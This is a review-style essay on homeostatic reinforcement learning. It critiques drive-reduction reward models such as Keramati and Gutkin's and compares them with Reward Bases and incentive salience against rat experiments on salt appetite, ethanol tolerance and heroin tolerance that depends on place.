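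Scoring a dead agent as though it were stuck at its final drive is a reasonable deterrent to starvation or dehydration, because these deaths happen at a very high drive. But the rule works badly for a predator or a fall, which can kill an animal that is close to its set point. The agent gains by staying alive only if the discounted average of its future drives is lower than its present drive, and an agent at its set point can never meet this condition. A sudden death there scores zero, the same as perfect stability forever, while an ordinary life in which the agent sometimes gets hungry scores slightly less than zero.

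Neither version of the theorem accounts for the agent's death. The 2014 proof excludes it by considering only paths that reach the set point. Laurencon and colleagues describe their measure of deviation as covering the agent's remaining lifetime, but they integrate it to infinity. Stopping the integral at death would be worse, because the agent could then reduce its total deviation by dying sooner.

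One fix is to count the state of the dead body as the last step, so that death brings a huge rise in drive. Another is to punish death directly. The sepsis model replaces the usual reward with −250 when the simulated patient dies and +250 when the patient recovers. Hugues Bersini's 1994 design, which Keramati and Gutkin cite as a forerunner, punished an agent whenever its internal state left a predefined safe zone.

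In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal to balance two nutrients. Its reward was 100 times the drop in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for posture and movement. The animal died when either nutrient left the range from −1 to 1, but the stated reward had no separate penalty for death. Drifting from the set point to the edge of that range lost the animal at least 100 units of reward before discounting, so it still had a strong reason to eat. But if both nutrients were running out, it would score better by dying when one reached the limit than by surviving until both were close to it.

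### The reviewers' objections

*eLife* rejected Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, then accepted a revised version after an appeal and published the reviews with the authors' replies. One reviewer objected that the main theorem was true by construction, because the paper's definitions of drive and reward made it unsurprising that seeking reward led to the set point. Friston found the application of optimal control to homeostasis "a little self-evident" and thought the harder problem was to explain why homeostasis should require optimal control. In reply, the authors added the words "Within this framework" to the abstract's claim of a proof.

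The objection is mostly right. The algebra is not specific to bodies. If D were a rat's distance from the north wall of its cage, the same steps would prove that a rat rewarded for approaching the wall should stay near it. The proof cannot show that brains compute reward this way, which requires experiments. But the proof does rule out getting thirsty on purpose, whereas the older rule of deprivation times a fixed value does so only if it also punishes growing thirst. A later review of energy homeostasis, with Hulme as corresponding author, repeats the complaint and argues that control theory and reinforcement learning approach homeostasis through circular definitions or unprincipled drive functions.

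Friston objected that the discount factor γ, like the exponents, was ad hoc. He contrasted this with Bayesian accounts, in which the reliability of the environment determines the best rate of discounting. The theorem holds for any exponents and any γ below 1, but the best policy can change with each of them, as the spike to 30 shows. When another reviewer raised the issue of fine-tuning, Keramati and Gutkin replied that the main patterns in their simulations hold for a wide range of parameters. They also said they had chosen the values to match the first part of each experiment and then used them to predict the rest.

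The most damaging objection concerned lethal states. In the argument for discounting, an undiscounted agent might let its temperature rise to 45 °C and then cool down to 37 °C, with the reward for cooling cancelling the punishment for overheating. The reviewer called this "bizarre" because an animal that reaches 45 °C dies.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive, so an animal that dies at 45 °C, with a high final drive, receives a low total. Suppose the animal starts at a drive of 10 and the detour carries a one-in-ten chance of death at a drive of 50. If both routes otherwise end at a drive of zero, the detour's expected total is 10 − 5 = 5, while the safe route earns 10. The undiscounted agent therefore already avoids the danger, and discounting adds a reason to avoid deviations that the animal survives.

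Keramati and Gutkin responded with a new simulation. An agent starts 30 units from the set point and moves one unit up or down on each trial. It knows nothing at first, so it moves at random, but a long run of steps in one direction is unlikely because the chance of z consecutive steps the same way is 1 in 2ᶻ. When the agent turns back and reaches a state it has visited before, it is less likely to step outward again because it was punished for doing so from there. Over a million trials, the agent never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 trials each, the greatest distance was 61 units, and their average position settled at the set point.

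This shows that a learner can avoid extreme states without first visiting them, at least when danger approaches in small steps rather than all at once, as with a poisonous berry. The limit is also just the furthest point that any agent reached, and it rose from 40 to 61 when the simulation included more agents. If 45 units were fatal, at least one of the 100,000 agents would have died.

The simulation also doesn't support the argument for discounting. Keramati and Gutkin report that agents also avoided extremes when the discount factor was 0 or 1. With a factor of 1, this is probably because an agent receives the punishment for a step outward immediately, before it has learned that returning will offset it. In the second round of review, another reviewer was still not sure that Keramati and Gutkin had fully answered the question about shortest paths.

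The reviewer who raised the lethal states also suggested a simpler explanation of discounting, that the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin agreed that this made sense and withdrew their claim to have the only explanation, but said they had found no other mathematical one. A simple one exists. If a future reward has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing at each step, its expected value is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, which is discounting with γ = 0.9.

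## How learned values follow a changing internal state

A thirsty rat learns that pressing a lever brings two units of water. If the rat was 10 units short during training, each press gave a reward of 5.5 (with n = 4 and m = 3, as before), and a Q-learning algorithm eventually stores that value for the lever. The next day the rat is only 4 units short, so a press gives a reward of 3.8. Once the rat has drunk its fill, the reward is −2.5. The stored value stays at 5.5 until new prediction errors correct it, and by then the rat's thirst may have changed again.

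Every value learned from drive reduction has this problem, because the reward depends on the internal state. The proposed solutions differ mainly in what the animal has to store.

### Treating need as part of the situation

The most direct solution is to include the internal state in the learner's state. "At the lever, 10 units short" and "at the lever, 4 units short" then become separate situations with separate values, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies to them. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin noted that this approach is guaranteed in theory to reach the best policy, and they adopted it in their 2014 paper. Animals can similarly learn to respond only in a certain motivational state, such as a drug-induced one.

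The number of values to learn multiplies when they depend on internal state as well as location. A rat in a maze with 36 squares has 36 values to learn if only location matters. If it also has three needs, each with ten possible levels, it has 36 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 36,000. Keramati and Gutkin thought this made learning practically impossible without some way of exploiting the redundancy in the larger space. Much of that space is redundant because a corridor leads to the same place however thirsty the rat is.

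Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) add in *Reward Bases* that such a learner starts with no information about how need affects value. It has to learn from experience that food is worth more when it is hungry, and it may have no basis for estimating value in an internal state it has never been in.

### Predicting the outcome and recomputing its worth

A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value when needed. The rat would remember that the lever gives two units of water, so K = 2, and calculate D(H) − D(H + K) from its present thirst. As its thirst eases, the calculated value falls, even if the rat has not pressed the lever again.

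Planning with a model requires a lot of computation when an action's consequences unfold over many steps, because the animal has to search a branching tree of possible futures. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain that an animal can learn a model from little experience but needs heavy calculation to use it, whereas stored values take a lot of experience to learn but are then available immediately.

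The rat also needs to know how much the water will reduce its drive in its present state. Keramati and Gutkin suggested that it could either taste the water and register how rewarding it was, or estimate the drive reduction directly. They proposed that animals rely on tasting when they choose actions for their consequences, and on direct estimation for Pavlovian responses, the automatic reactions that a cue such as a light comes to trigger.

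### Rescaling every habit

A habit, in this literature, is a response that runs on a stored value with no record of the outcome behind it. After a shift from hunger to thirst, the habit system has no way to tell which of its values concern water. Keramati and Gutkin proposed that it makes the best of this by multiplying all of them by the same ratio:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) × D(H₁) / D(H₀)

Here H₀ is the internal state during training and H₁ is the present one. The rule is a version of Hull's idea that drive energises all habits, and some researchers argue that hunger invigorates water-seeking habits as well as food-seeking ones.

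Keramati and Gutkin state that the rule is exact only when every deficit grows or shrinks by the same factor. With their drive function, the rule can be inexact even then. The table shows a rat that learned, at a deficit of 10, a value of 5.5 for two units of water.

| Present state | Actual value of two units | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 short of water | 7.1 | 14.0 |
| 5 short of water | 4.2 | 2.2 |
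| 10 short of food, no thirst | about 0 | 5.5 |
| At the set point | −2.5 | 0 |

At a deficit of 5, the rescaled value of 2.2 is correct for one unit of water. Rescaling works if the dose shrinks with the deficit, as it would for a rat that always drinks until it is satisfied, but fails for a fixed dose.

The third row shows the more serious error, because the rat is hungry and the rule still sends it to the water lever. Real rats sometimes do this. Dayan and Berridge describe a 1952 study by Donald Thistlethwaite in which rats trained for a long time in a maze while thirsty. When they were suddenly hungry, they kept going to the water and ignored the food, and switched only after eating in the maze while hungry.

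### A separate value for each need

Millidge and colleagues' model, Reward Bases, stores one value per need for each situation. The food value of a place is the discounted total of food that the animal can expect from there on, its water value is the same for water, and temporal-difference learning trains each with its own prediction error. When the animal has to choose, it weights these values by its current needs:

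V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose a corridor has a food value of 6 and a water value of 2. The corridor is worth 6 to a rat that is only hungry, with weights of 1 for food and 0 for water. If the rat becomes thirsty instead, the weights swap and the corridor is worth 2, without the rat relearning either value.

Reward Bases also needs little memory. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three types of object, it stored 36 × 3 = 108 numbers. The successor representation, an older method that also allows instant revaluation, stored 36 × 36 = 1,296 because it records how often each square is likely to follow each other square. When Millidge and colleagues repeatedly changed which object was valuable, the two methods performed about equally well, and both beat ordinary temporal-difference learning.

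Both still needed some retraining after each change, which Millidge and colleagues attribute to the agents' limited experience. Another reason is probably that a stored food value is the amount of food the agent will get if it keeps behaving as it did during training, but a change in need should change its behaviour.

Reward Bases can approximate drive reduction if each weight is the slope of the drive function along the axis for that need. The weighted sum is then close to the right reward for small doses but inaccurate for large ones, as is the older rule of multiplying deprivation by a fixed value. The model also requires the brain to have a suitable list of needs in advance, whereas the successor representation can handle any new reward.

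If the brain works this way, different dopamine neurons should carry prediction errors for different rewards. Millidge and colleagues found some sign of this in existing recordings from one monkey, where 7 of 19 neurons responded differently to cues for juice and for banana. The sample is tiny, however, and most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors. Independently of this evidence, designers of artificial agents have arrived at a similar architecture that has a separate module for each need.

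### Incentive salience

Incentive salience is the attractiveness that makes an animal approach and want a reward or a cue for one. Berridge traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1980s Toates proposed that the state of the body affects how attractive a cue is, much as it does for the reward itself, so hunger makes the smell of cooking more enticing.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put this into equations. The brain learns values in the usual way and leaves them alone. When the animal meets a cue again, a factor κ adjusts the reward that it associates with the cue:

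incentive salience = κ × r + γ × (stored value of the next state)

κ is 1 if the body is in the same state as during training, above 1 if the relevant appetite has grown, and below 1 if it has shrunk. Each appetite has its own κ, so hunger acts mainly on cues for food.

Multiplying r by a positive κ cannot turn a bad outcome into a good one, so Zhang and colleagues model such changes by adding the logarithm of κ to r instead. With r = −1.3 and κ = 5, multiplication gives −6.5, while addition gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3. They also considered letting κ be negative, but that would reverse the order of similar outcomes, making the most disgusting of three salt solutions the most attractive and the mildest the least attractive.

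In both versions, κ acts only on the immediate reward. The value of a cue that comes just before food therefore changes with hunger, while an earlier cue that predicts this cue keeps its stored value. In Reward Bases, hunger would scale the food value of both cues equally. Dayan and Berridge review evidence that is closer to Zhang and colleagues' prediction. When an outcome changes in value, the values of cues paired directly with it change at once, while those of cues that gained their value through another cue change less.

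Berridge worked on both papers, and acknowledges in the later one that the 2009 model captures the change in a cue's value without explaining how the brain produces it. For κ to act on the right cue, the brain has to remember what that cue predicted, and a single stored value doesn't contain that information.

### The salt-cue experiment

The clearest test of these ideas is in Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of a chamber wall. After one lever appeared, a solution about three times as salty as seawater was always squirted into the rat's mouth. Another lever was followed by sugar solution, and the third by nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite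 wall.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt, so this state was new to them. The next day, the salt lever appeared without the salt solution. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change.

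Later that day the rats tasted the salt again and showed signs of liking it, but this did not make the salt lever more attractive. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong salt solution since. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made the rats readier to approach levers in general. This cannot fully explain the result, because the rats continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing.

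Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, found a similar effect with places. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. When the compartments were later empty, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. The rats' preferences switched when their deprivation states were reversed.

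A learner that stores one value per cue fails this test, because its value for the salt lever stays negative until it tastes salt in the new state. Rescaling makes the prediction worse. If the drive has risen, the rule multiplies a negative value by a number above 1, so the lever should become more repulsive. Treating the internal state as part of the situation does not help much, because the rats had never experienced a situation that included salt deficiency.

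A model-based learner can pass this test, but only if it estimates drive reduction directly, because all its memories of how salt tasted are bad. For a body short of salt, the estimated drive reduction, D(H) − D(H + K), is positive the first time, provided that the rat has an inborn target for sodium and can recognise salt by taste.

The Reward Bases model passes the test with similar assumptions. The rat keeps a running estimate of the salt that each cue predicts, and the weight on salt changes from negative to positive when the rat becomes salt-deprived. Millidge and colleagues suggest making the weight proportional to the deficit, but the weight would then be zero at the set point, and the model would predict that the rat is indifferent to the salt lever. In the experiment, trained rats that were not salt-deprived fled from the lever. Drive reduction explains this avoidance better, because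 any dose of salt taken at the set point increases the drive.

Millidge and colleagues object that homeostatic reinforcement learning stores a single overall value and so cannot explain the rats' immediate approach. This is true of its simplest form, but Keramati and Gutkin had already described the model-based alternative in 2011. They supported it by citing Pavlovian responses to outcomes that an animal had never experienced in its current state.

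Dayan and Berridge conclude from the experiment that Pavlovian learning can be model-based, while Millidge and colleagues say that no model is necessary. The two views are closer than they sound, because both require the brain to store something about what the cue predicts as well as how good or bad the outcome was. They differ over whether the brain stores the outcome itself or just a total for each need. Dayan and Berridge also cite a 1982 finding that rats without a neocortex can still adjust what they have learned to a new salt appetite, so the mechanism probably does not require elaborate planning.

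### When animals have to taste first

Actions that animals choose for their consequences often fail to adjust in this way. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine explained this through incentive learning, in which an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state.

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other earned sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats performed the action that earned sugar solution more only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty, even though they now needed liquid.

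*Animal emotion* reviews a 1992 study by Balleine in which rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. In a later test without food, hungry rats pressed no more than fed rats. Other rats had eaten one of the foods while hungry before the test, and their pressing reflected its higher value. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) reports the same kind of learning in mice.

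These results limit where the drive-reduction formula applies. If a rat could always calculate D(H) − D(H + K) for an outcome it remembered, it would not need to taste that outcome again. Keramati and Gutkin's division between Pavlovian responses and deliberate actions accommodates both sets of results, but they designed it to do so. Some independent support comes from Dayan and Berridge, who report that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors suppresses the value of Pavlovian cues but leaves incentive learning intact.

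Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested in 2005 that the planning system may instead calculate the new value, but with low confidence because the state is unfamiliar. The habit system receives no information about the change, so the confidence assigned to its values does not fall, and it controls behaviour until the animal resolves the uncertainty by tasting the outcome.

Another possibility is that salt is a special case. A rat may recognise the taste of salt from birth but have to learn that a new type of pellet relieves hunger. The evidence on this is mixed. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which salt-deprived rats did not perform an action that had earned salt until they had tasted salt again, and a 1968 study in which salt-deprived rats pressed the lever immediately. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever in the 1968 study also acted as a Pavlovian cue. This may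 be right, but it makes the division hard to test, since a rat can also see and approach any lever it can press.

### Did the theory reinvent incentive salience?

When *eLife* first considered Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, a reviewer wrote that they had "merely reinvented the incentive-salience wheel". The reviewer was objecting to their use of the learned value of cues and actions to explain why animals eat or drink before they have any deficit. The reviewer argued that if a learned value can move an animal that has no deficit to reduce, the explanation is an incentive theory rather than a drive theory.

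Keramati and Gutkin replied that in their theory, the internal state determines the reward during learning, so the stored value already reflects it. In incentive salience theory, as they read it, the animal learns values as if it were always in one reference state, and its present state multiplies them later. They argued that this cannot explain how an animal prepares for a future need. When a cue signals that a rat is about to get an injection that will chill it, the rat's temperature is still normal, so its present state gives it no motive to warm up.

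The distinction is real, but this argument against incentive salience is weak. It depends on the assumption that a body at its set point contributes no motivation. In Zhang and colleagues' model, κ is 1 whenever the body is in the same state as during training, so the stored value is unchanged. A rat that always met the cue at normal temperature would act on whatever it had learned about the cue. The reply also addresses only the multiplicative version of the model, and Zhang and colleagues had introduced the additive version specifically to account for the kind of change from disgust to attraction later seen with the salt lever.

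## Anticipatory responses and learned tolerance

Anticipatory responses counter a disturbance of the internal state before it occurs. For example, animals shiver at a cue that usually comes before cold, release insulin before a meal, and eat and drink before they have any detectable shortage. Hull's theory does not predict these responses, since it holds that an animal with no drive should not respond at all. Shivering at normal temperature also moves a rat away from its set point, which counts as punishment if reward is defined as drive reduction.

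Keramati and Gutkin explain anticipatory responses by the discounted sum of future rewards. Shivering early brings a small punishment immediately, but if it prevents a larger one later, a rat gets a higher total reward than if it had waited.

### The ethanol experiment

Their main example is Mansfield and Cunningham's *Conditioning and extinction of tolerance to the hypothermic effect of ethanol in rats* (1980). As Keramati and Gutkin describe the experiment, the rats received a distinctive cue followed by an ethanol injection each day for eight days. Mansfield and Cunningham measured the rats' temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes after the injection. It fell significantly below normal on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over the eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without ethanol, and their temperature rose significantly above normal. After four days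 of the cue alone, this response had weakened, and when the ethanol injections resumed, the rats again cooled more.

A rat can become tolerant because its liver clears ethanol faster or because its cells react less to it, but neither change explains the rise in temperature on the ninth day, when the rats had no ethanol. The rats must have learned to produce heat at the cue. Psychologists call this a conditioned compensatory response, a learned reaction to a cue that opposes the effect the cue predicts.

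Other laboratories found the same pattern. *The role of conditional drug responses in tolerance to the hypothermic effects* (1981) reports that rats showed tolerance to ethanol only in the surroundings where they usually received it, that a placebo given there raised their body temperature, and that repeated placebo injections seemed to remove the tolerance. Muñoz Zamora, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Cold memories control whole-body thermoregulatory responses*, got a similar result without a drug. They kept mice in a chamber at 4 °C on three training days. When the mice later returned to it at 21 °C, their metabolic rate and core temperature rose, most strongly in the first few hours. Neither mice that had known the chamber only at 21 °C nor mice exposed to the smell of a predator showed such a lasting rise, so novelty and general stress are unlikely explanations.

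Some tests of learned tolerance have been less conclusive. If tolerance depends on a learned response, a startling distraction should disrupt it. In *Attenuation of ethanol tolerance by a novel stimulus*, rats had become so tolerant that ethanol no longer cooled them, but their temperature fell sharply when they saw a strobe light after the injection. However, the same laboratory later noted in *Disruption of tolerance to the ataxic effect of ethanol* that novel stimuli also deepen the cooling in rats receiving ethanol for the first time, so the light may have added to the drug's effect rather than disrupted tolerance.

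Cunningham and Hallett (1991), in *Taste cues control ethanol-induced conditioned taste avoidance but not conditioned tolerance*, gave rats one flavour before each of 16 ethanol injections and another before each of 16 saline injections. The rats became tolerant and learned to dislike the ethanol flavour, but their tolerance was the same whichever flavour came before the ethanol. A learner that treated all cues alike would have used the flavour, since it predicted the drug perfectly. Cunningham and Hallett suggest that rats link tastes more readily with what is safe to swallow, and places with changes in temperature. Neither the drive function nor Q-learning includes this preference, so a modeller would have to add it.

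### A small version of the model

Keramati and Gutkin included a three-step version of the problem in their 2011 paper. Suppose cold lowers a rat's temperature by 2 degrees one step after a cue, and the rat recovers one step later. Let n = 4, m = 3 and γ = 0.9. A deviation of 2 degrees then produces a drive of 2.52, and a deviation of 1 degree produces a drive of 1.

A rat that does nothing gets a reward of 0 at the cue, −2.52 when the cold arrives and 2.52 when it recovers, for a discounted total of −2.27 + 2.04 = −0.23. A rat that first warms itself by 1 degree gets −1 immediately. The cold then takes it from 1 degree too warm to 1 degree too cold, which leaves the drive unchanged and gives a reward of 0, and recovery brings 1. Its discounted total is −1 + 0 + 0.81 = −0.19, which is higher, so the rat should warm itself. The table compares other amounts of warming and adds a case in which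 the cold, and the extra heat that offsets it, last for three steps.

| Degrees of warming at the cue | Degrees too cold afterwards | Total reward, one step of cold | Total reward, three steps of cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.227 | −0.615 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.194 | −0.458 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.190 | −0.344 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.207 | −0.268 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.252 | −0.252 |

Keramati and Gutkin proved that the best response in the three-step problem is half the coming drop, provided that γ is just below 1. (At γ = 0.9 it is 0.84 degrees.) The rats, however, came to cancel nearly all of the cooling, probably because ethanol cooled them for hours, so the benefit of staying near normal temperature for that long outweighed being too warm for a short time. If the cold lasts three steps in the model, the best response is 1.87 degrees, or 94 per cent of the drop.

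The one-step result also depends on the curvature of the drive function. If n = m, warming by 1 degree scores −0.19 and doing nothing scores −0.18, because a degree of deviation now lowers the score slightly more than the discounted degree it prevents. The condition printed in the 2011 paper, m > n, widens this gap. With n = 3 and m = 4, doing nothing scores −0.15 and the 1-degree response still scores −0.19. The paper's own example of anticipation therefore needs the opposite condition, n > m, which was given in 2014. When the cold lasts three steps, preparation scores higher than doing nothing under any of these exponents.

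The 2011 paper predicts that a drug that makes an animal discount the future less would make it anticipate more. In the one-step example, however, the advantage of anticipating rises and then falls as the discount factor γ increases. At γ = 0.5, warming by 1 degree scores worse than doing nothing (−0.75 against −0.63). At γ = 0.9 it scores better by 0.037, but at γ = 0.99 the advantage shrinks to 0.005, and at γ = 1 both options score zero. An animal with noisy estimates might therefore anticipate most at an intermediate γ, so a drug that reduces discounting could increase or decrease anticipation.

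The 2014 simulation follows the ethanol experiment more closely. At each cue, an agent either starts a warming response or does nothing. Either way, ethanol arrives an hour later, and four temperature readings follow at half-hour intervals. The agent scores each choice by the discounted drive reductions over the next 24 hours. Averaged over 500 agents, the warming response became more frequent and the fall in temperature faded, as it did in the rats. When the simulated ethanol stopped, the response pushed temperature above the set point. But the agents started with the warming response and only had to learn whether to use it, so the simulation doesn't explain how an animal gets the size and timing of the response right. In a similar simulation by Yoshida and colleagues, an agent learns to shiver when a bell signals coming cold, and not to shiver at rest.

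In both simulations the agent learns from the deviation in temperature. An experiment on mice reported in *The importance of experience in the development of tolerance* (1983) supports this. For five days, some mice received ethanol in a chamber at about 36 °C, which kept them from cooling, and others received it at about 24 °C. On the sixth day all received ethanol at 24 °C. The mice from the warm chamber cooled about as much as mice that had never had the drug, although their blood and brain ethanol levels were no different from those of the mice from the cooler chamber, which had become tolerant. To develop tolerance, the mice had to experience the drop in body temperature as well as the ethanol.

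### Meals as disturbances

Food corrects an energy deficit, but it also raises blood glucose. In *The Eating Paradox* (1991), the psychologist Stephen Woods argued that a meal seriously disturbs the body's internal state, and that animals learn to tolerate food much as they learn to tolerate drugs. For example, they release insulin, which lowers blood glucose, before the food arrives.

*Understanding negative feedback and classical conditioning of autonomic responses in physiological regulation* (Ramsay and Woods, 2026) reviews tests that parallel those with ethanol. A cue that regularly comes before a meal triggers insulin release. The animal's glucose can rise too high if it eats without the cue, or fall too low if the cue comes without a meal. The calculation is the same as for temperature with the signs reversed, since the animal accepts slightly low glucose before the meal to avoid very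 high glucose during it.

### Drug tolerance that depends on place

The psychologist Shepard Siegel applied the same reasoning to opioids, which kill by suppressing breathing. Siegel, Hinson and colleagues (1982), in *Heroin "Overdose" Death*, injected rats with heroin 15 times, on alternate days, and raised the dose from 1 to 8 mg/kg. On the days between, the rats received a harmless sugar solution in a different room. Then all the rats received one large dose of heroin, half of the experienced rats in the heroin room and half in the other. The death rates, as Ramsay and Woods give them, were:

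| Heroin history | Room on the test day | Died |
|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 96.4% |
| 15 injections | Room without heroin before | 64.3% |
| 15 injections | Usual heroin room | 32.4% |

The two experienced groups had identical drug histories, but changing rooms doubled the death rate. The rats in the wrong room lacked the cues that normally came before heroin. Novelty doesn't explain the extra deaths, because both rooms were familiar. Experience lowered the death rate by 32 percentage points even in the wrong room, and the usual room lowered it by another 32, so place accounts for only half of the protection. This fits with *Narrative review of the scientific and methodological explanations for 101 mechanisms*, which treats behavioural tolerance as one type of opioid tolerance, alongside changes in neurons and changes in how much of the drug reaches its receptors.

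Siegel (2016) argues in *The heroin overdose mystery* that some human overdoses have the same cause, because a user who takes heroin among unfamiliar cues does not make the usual protective response, and that overdose prevention should take this into account. The human evidence is much weaker. *Pavlovian conditioning as a risk factor of heroin 'overdose' death* describes Siegel's interviews with ten overdose survivors, seven of whom had taken the drug in an unusual setting. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often users inject in unusual settings and come to no harm. Siegel and Ellsworth, in *Pavlovian conditioning and death from apparent overdose of medically prescribed morphine*, add a single patient whose death fits the theory. Street heroin of unexpected strength, a return to the old dose after a break, and mixing drugs could also explain deaths like these.

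### Conditioned responses that go the same way as the drug

Some learned drug responses mimic the drug's effect rather than compensate for it. For example, rats that have repeatedly received amphetamine or cocaine in one cage become more active there after an injection of plain saline. A simple compensatory theory predicts that the cage would make them sluggish.

Eikelboom and Stewart argued in *Conditioning of Drug-Induced Physiological Responses* (1982) that a cue comes to trigger the nervous system's own response to a drug, which may oppose or match the drug's observed effect. If alcohol lets heat escape through the skin, the brain detects the cooling and makes the body produce heat, so the conditioned response is warming, which opposes the drug's effect. If a drug instead acts on the brain's input and makes a normal body temperature register as cold, the brain again makes the body produce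 heat, but here warming is the drug's observed effect, so the conditioned response matches it. Whether a response matches or opposes an effect also depends on what is measured. Insulin released in response to a cue before a meal matches the meal's effect on insulin but opposes its effect on glucose.

A drive-reduction learner can account for false input if it computes drive from the temperature it senses. Stimulants are harder to account for because running about a cage doesn't obviously reduce any deficit. To explain this behaviour, a modeller would need to name the regulated variable or argue, as one model of addiction does, that cocaine shifts a set point.

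### Allostasis and two other accounts

Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer coined the word allostasis in 1988 to mean stability through change. In their view, the brain predicts what the body will need and adjusts the body beforehand. For instance, blood pressure rises when a person expects exertion and falls during sleep. Sterling regards both changes as good regulation, not as failures to hold blood pressure at one correct value.

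Keramati and Gutkin take allostasis to mean a shifting set point. A cue for ethanol might raise a rat's target temperature from 37 °C to 38 °C. At 37 °C the rat is then a degree below its target, and ordinary negative feedback warms it. This account does not require reward, but it leaves unexplained how the rat learns when to move the target and by how much.

Cold already makes a rat produce heat by reflex. In Ramsay and Woods's account, after enough pairings with cold, the cue triggers the same heat production through the same tissues, and the learned response adds to the unlearned one. The rat doesn't have to learn that warming itself is worthwhile. This account also predicts the result with the mice in the warm chamber, because the cold that the body detects triggers the learning. It implies that a learned response should rarely cancel a disturbance completely, since the learned response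 would fade if no disturbance remained to provoke the unlearned one.

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the set point stays fixed and the animal learns a policy. It warms itself because doing so has led to smaller deviations overall. Yoshida and colleagues point out that such an animal can look allostatic. All three accounts predict that the rat will warm up at the cue, overshoot when no ethanol follows, and stop responding this way after enough cues without ethanol. The ethanol experiment therefore isn't evidence for one account over the others, although Keramati and Gutkin present it as a success for theirs.

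### Would an animal learn an arbitrary action?

A learned policy can use any action that works, unlike a reflex, which is limited to responses the body already has. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that an animal can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold. They say that allostasis predicts only reflexes.

That contrast is too sharp. If the cue raised the rat's target temperature, the rat would be colder than its new target, and a rat that knew the lever brought warmth would have a reason to press it. A lever press also wouldn't contradict Ramsay and Woods, whose claim concerns automatic responses like heat production. They describe the role of learned actions, such as adjusting a thermostat or choosing clothes, as broadly recognised.

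A better test would use a lever that gives no warmth when pressed but cancels the cold due a minute later. Pressing it would not bring the rat's temperature closer to a raised set point, so a set-point shift alone would give the rat no reason to press, but a learner that adds up future reward should learn to press it. Rats learn to press levers to avoid electric shocks, so they would probably learn this too. Keramati and Gutkin had no such data for temperature and listed the lever as a prediction. The nearest evidence in the cold-memory study is that Muñoz Zamora and colleagues' mice later avoided the side of an apparatus where they had been cold. This learned behaviour would prevent a disturbance, but mice naturally avoid bad places, so it is a weak example of an arbitrary action.

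A different experiment could test whether heat production is a policy or a reflex. The experimenter would give ethanol after the cue only on days when the rat had started to warm itself. If the rat learns from consequences, it should stop warming itself, because staying at its normal temperature would prevent the injection, whereas a reflex should keep returning because each injection would renew the association between the cue and the cooling.

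Earlier research on heart rate favours the view that anticipatory warming is a reflex. In the late 1960s, Neal Miller's laboratory reported that paralysed rats could learn to change their heart rate for a reward. Barry Dworkin and Miller spent years trying to repeat the finding and reported in 1986 that they had failed. If reward has little direct effect on the heart, it may also have little on the tissues that produce heat. In that case, the 2014 simulation, which treats warming as an action that the agent chooses for its results, may describe a rat's choice of where to sit better than its shivering.

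## Taste, sham feeding and the difference between signal and need

A thirsty animal finds water rewarding from the first gulp, and its dopamine neurons respond within seconds. The water then takes 15 to 30 minutes to dilute the blood, according to The Scientist's *Why does drinking water feel so rewarding when one is parched*. This delay is a problem for a theory that defines reward as drive reduction, because the reward comes before the deficit has shrunk. If the reward came only when the deficit shrank, learning would be much harder, because by then a rat might also have groomed itself, explored a tunnel and eaten a seed, and it would have to work out which action had relieved its thirst.

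The rat also has to know when to stop drinking. Suppose it is 10 units short of water, drinks 2 units a minute and absorbs nothing for the first ten minutes. If it drank until its blood recovered, it would swallow 20 units, twice its deficit, before absorbing any.

### Reward computed from taste

Keramati and Gutkin's answer is that the taste, smell and feel of food give the animal an estimate of what the food will do to its body. They write this sensory estimate as K̂ and the real effect as K. The brain computes the reward at once, from the estimate:

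r(H, K̂) = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The internal state still changes by the real effect, from H to H + K. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution or earlier learning could supply the estimate. If the estimate is correct, the reward is the same as before but comes earlier.

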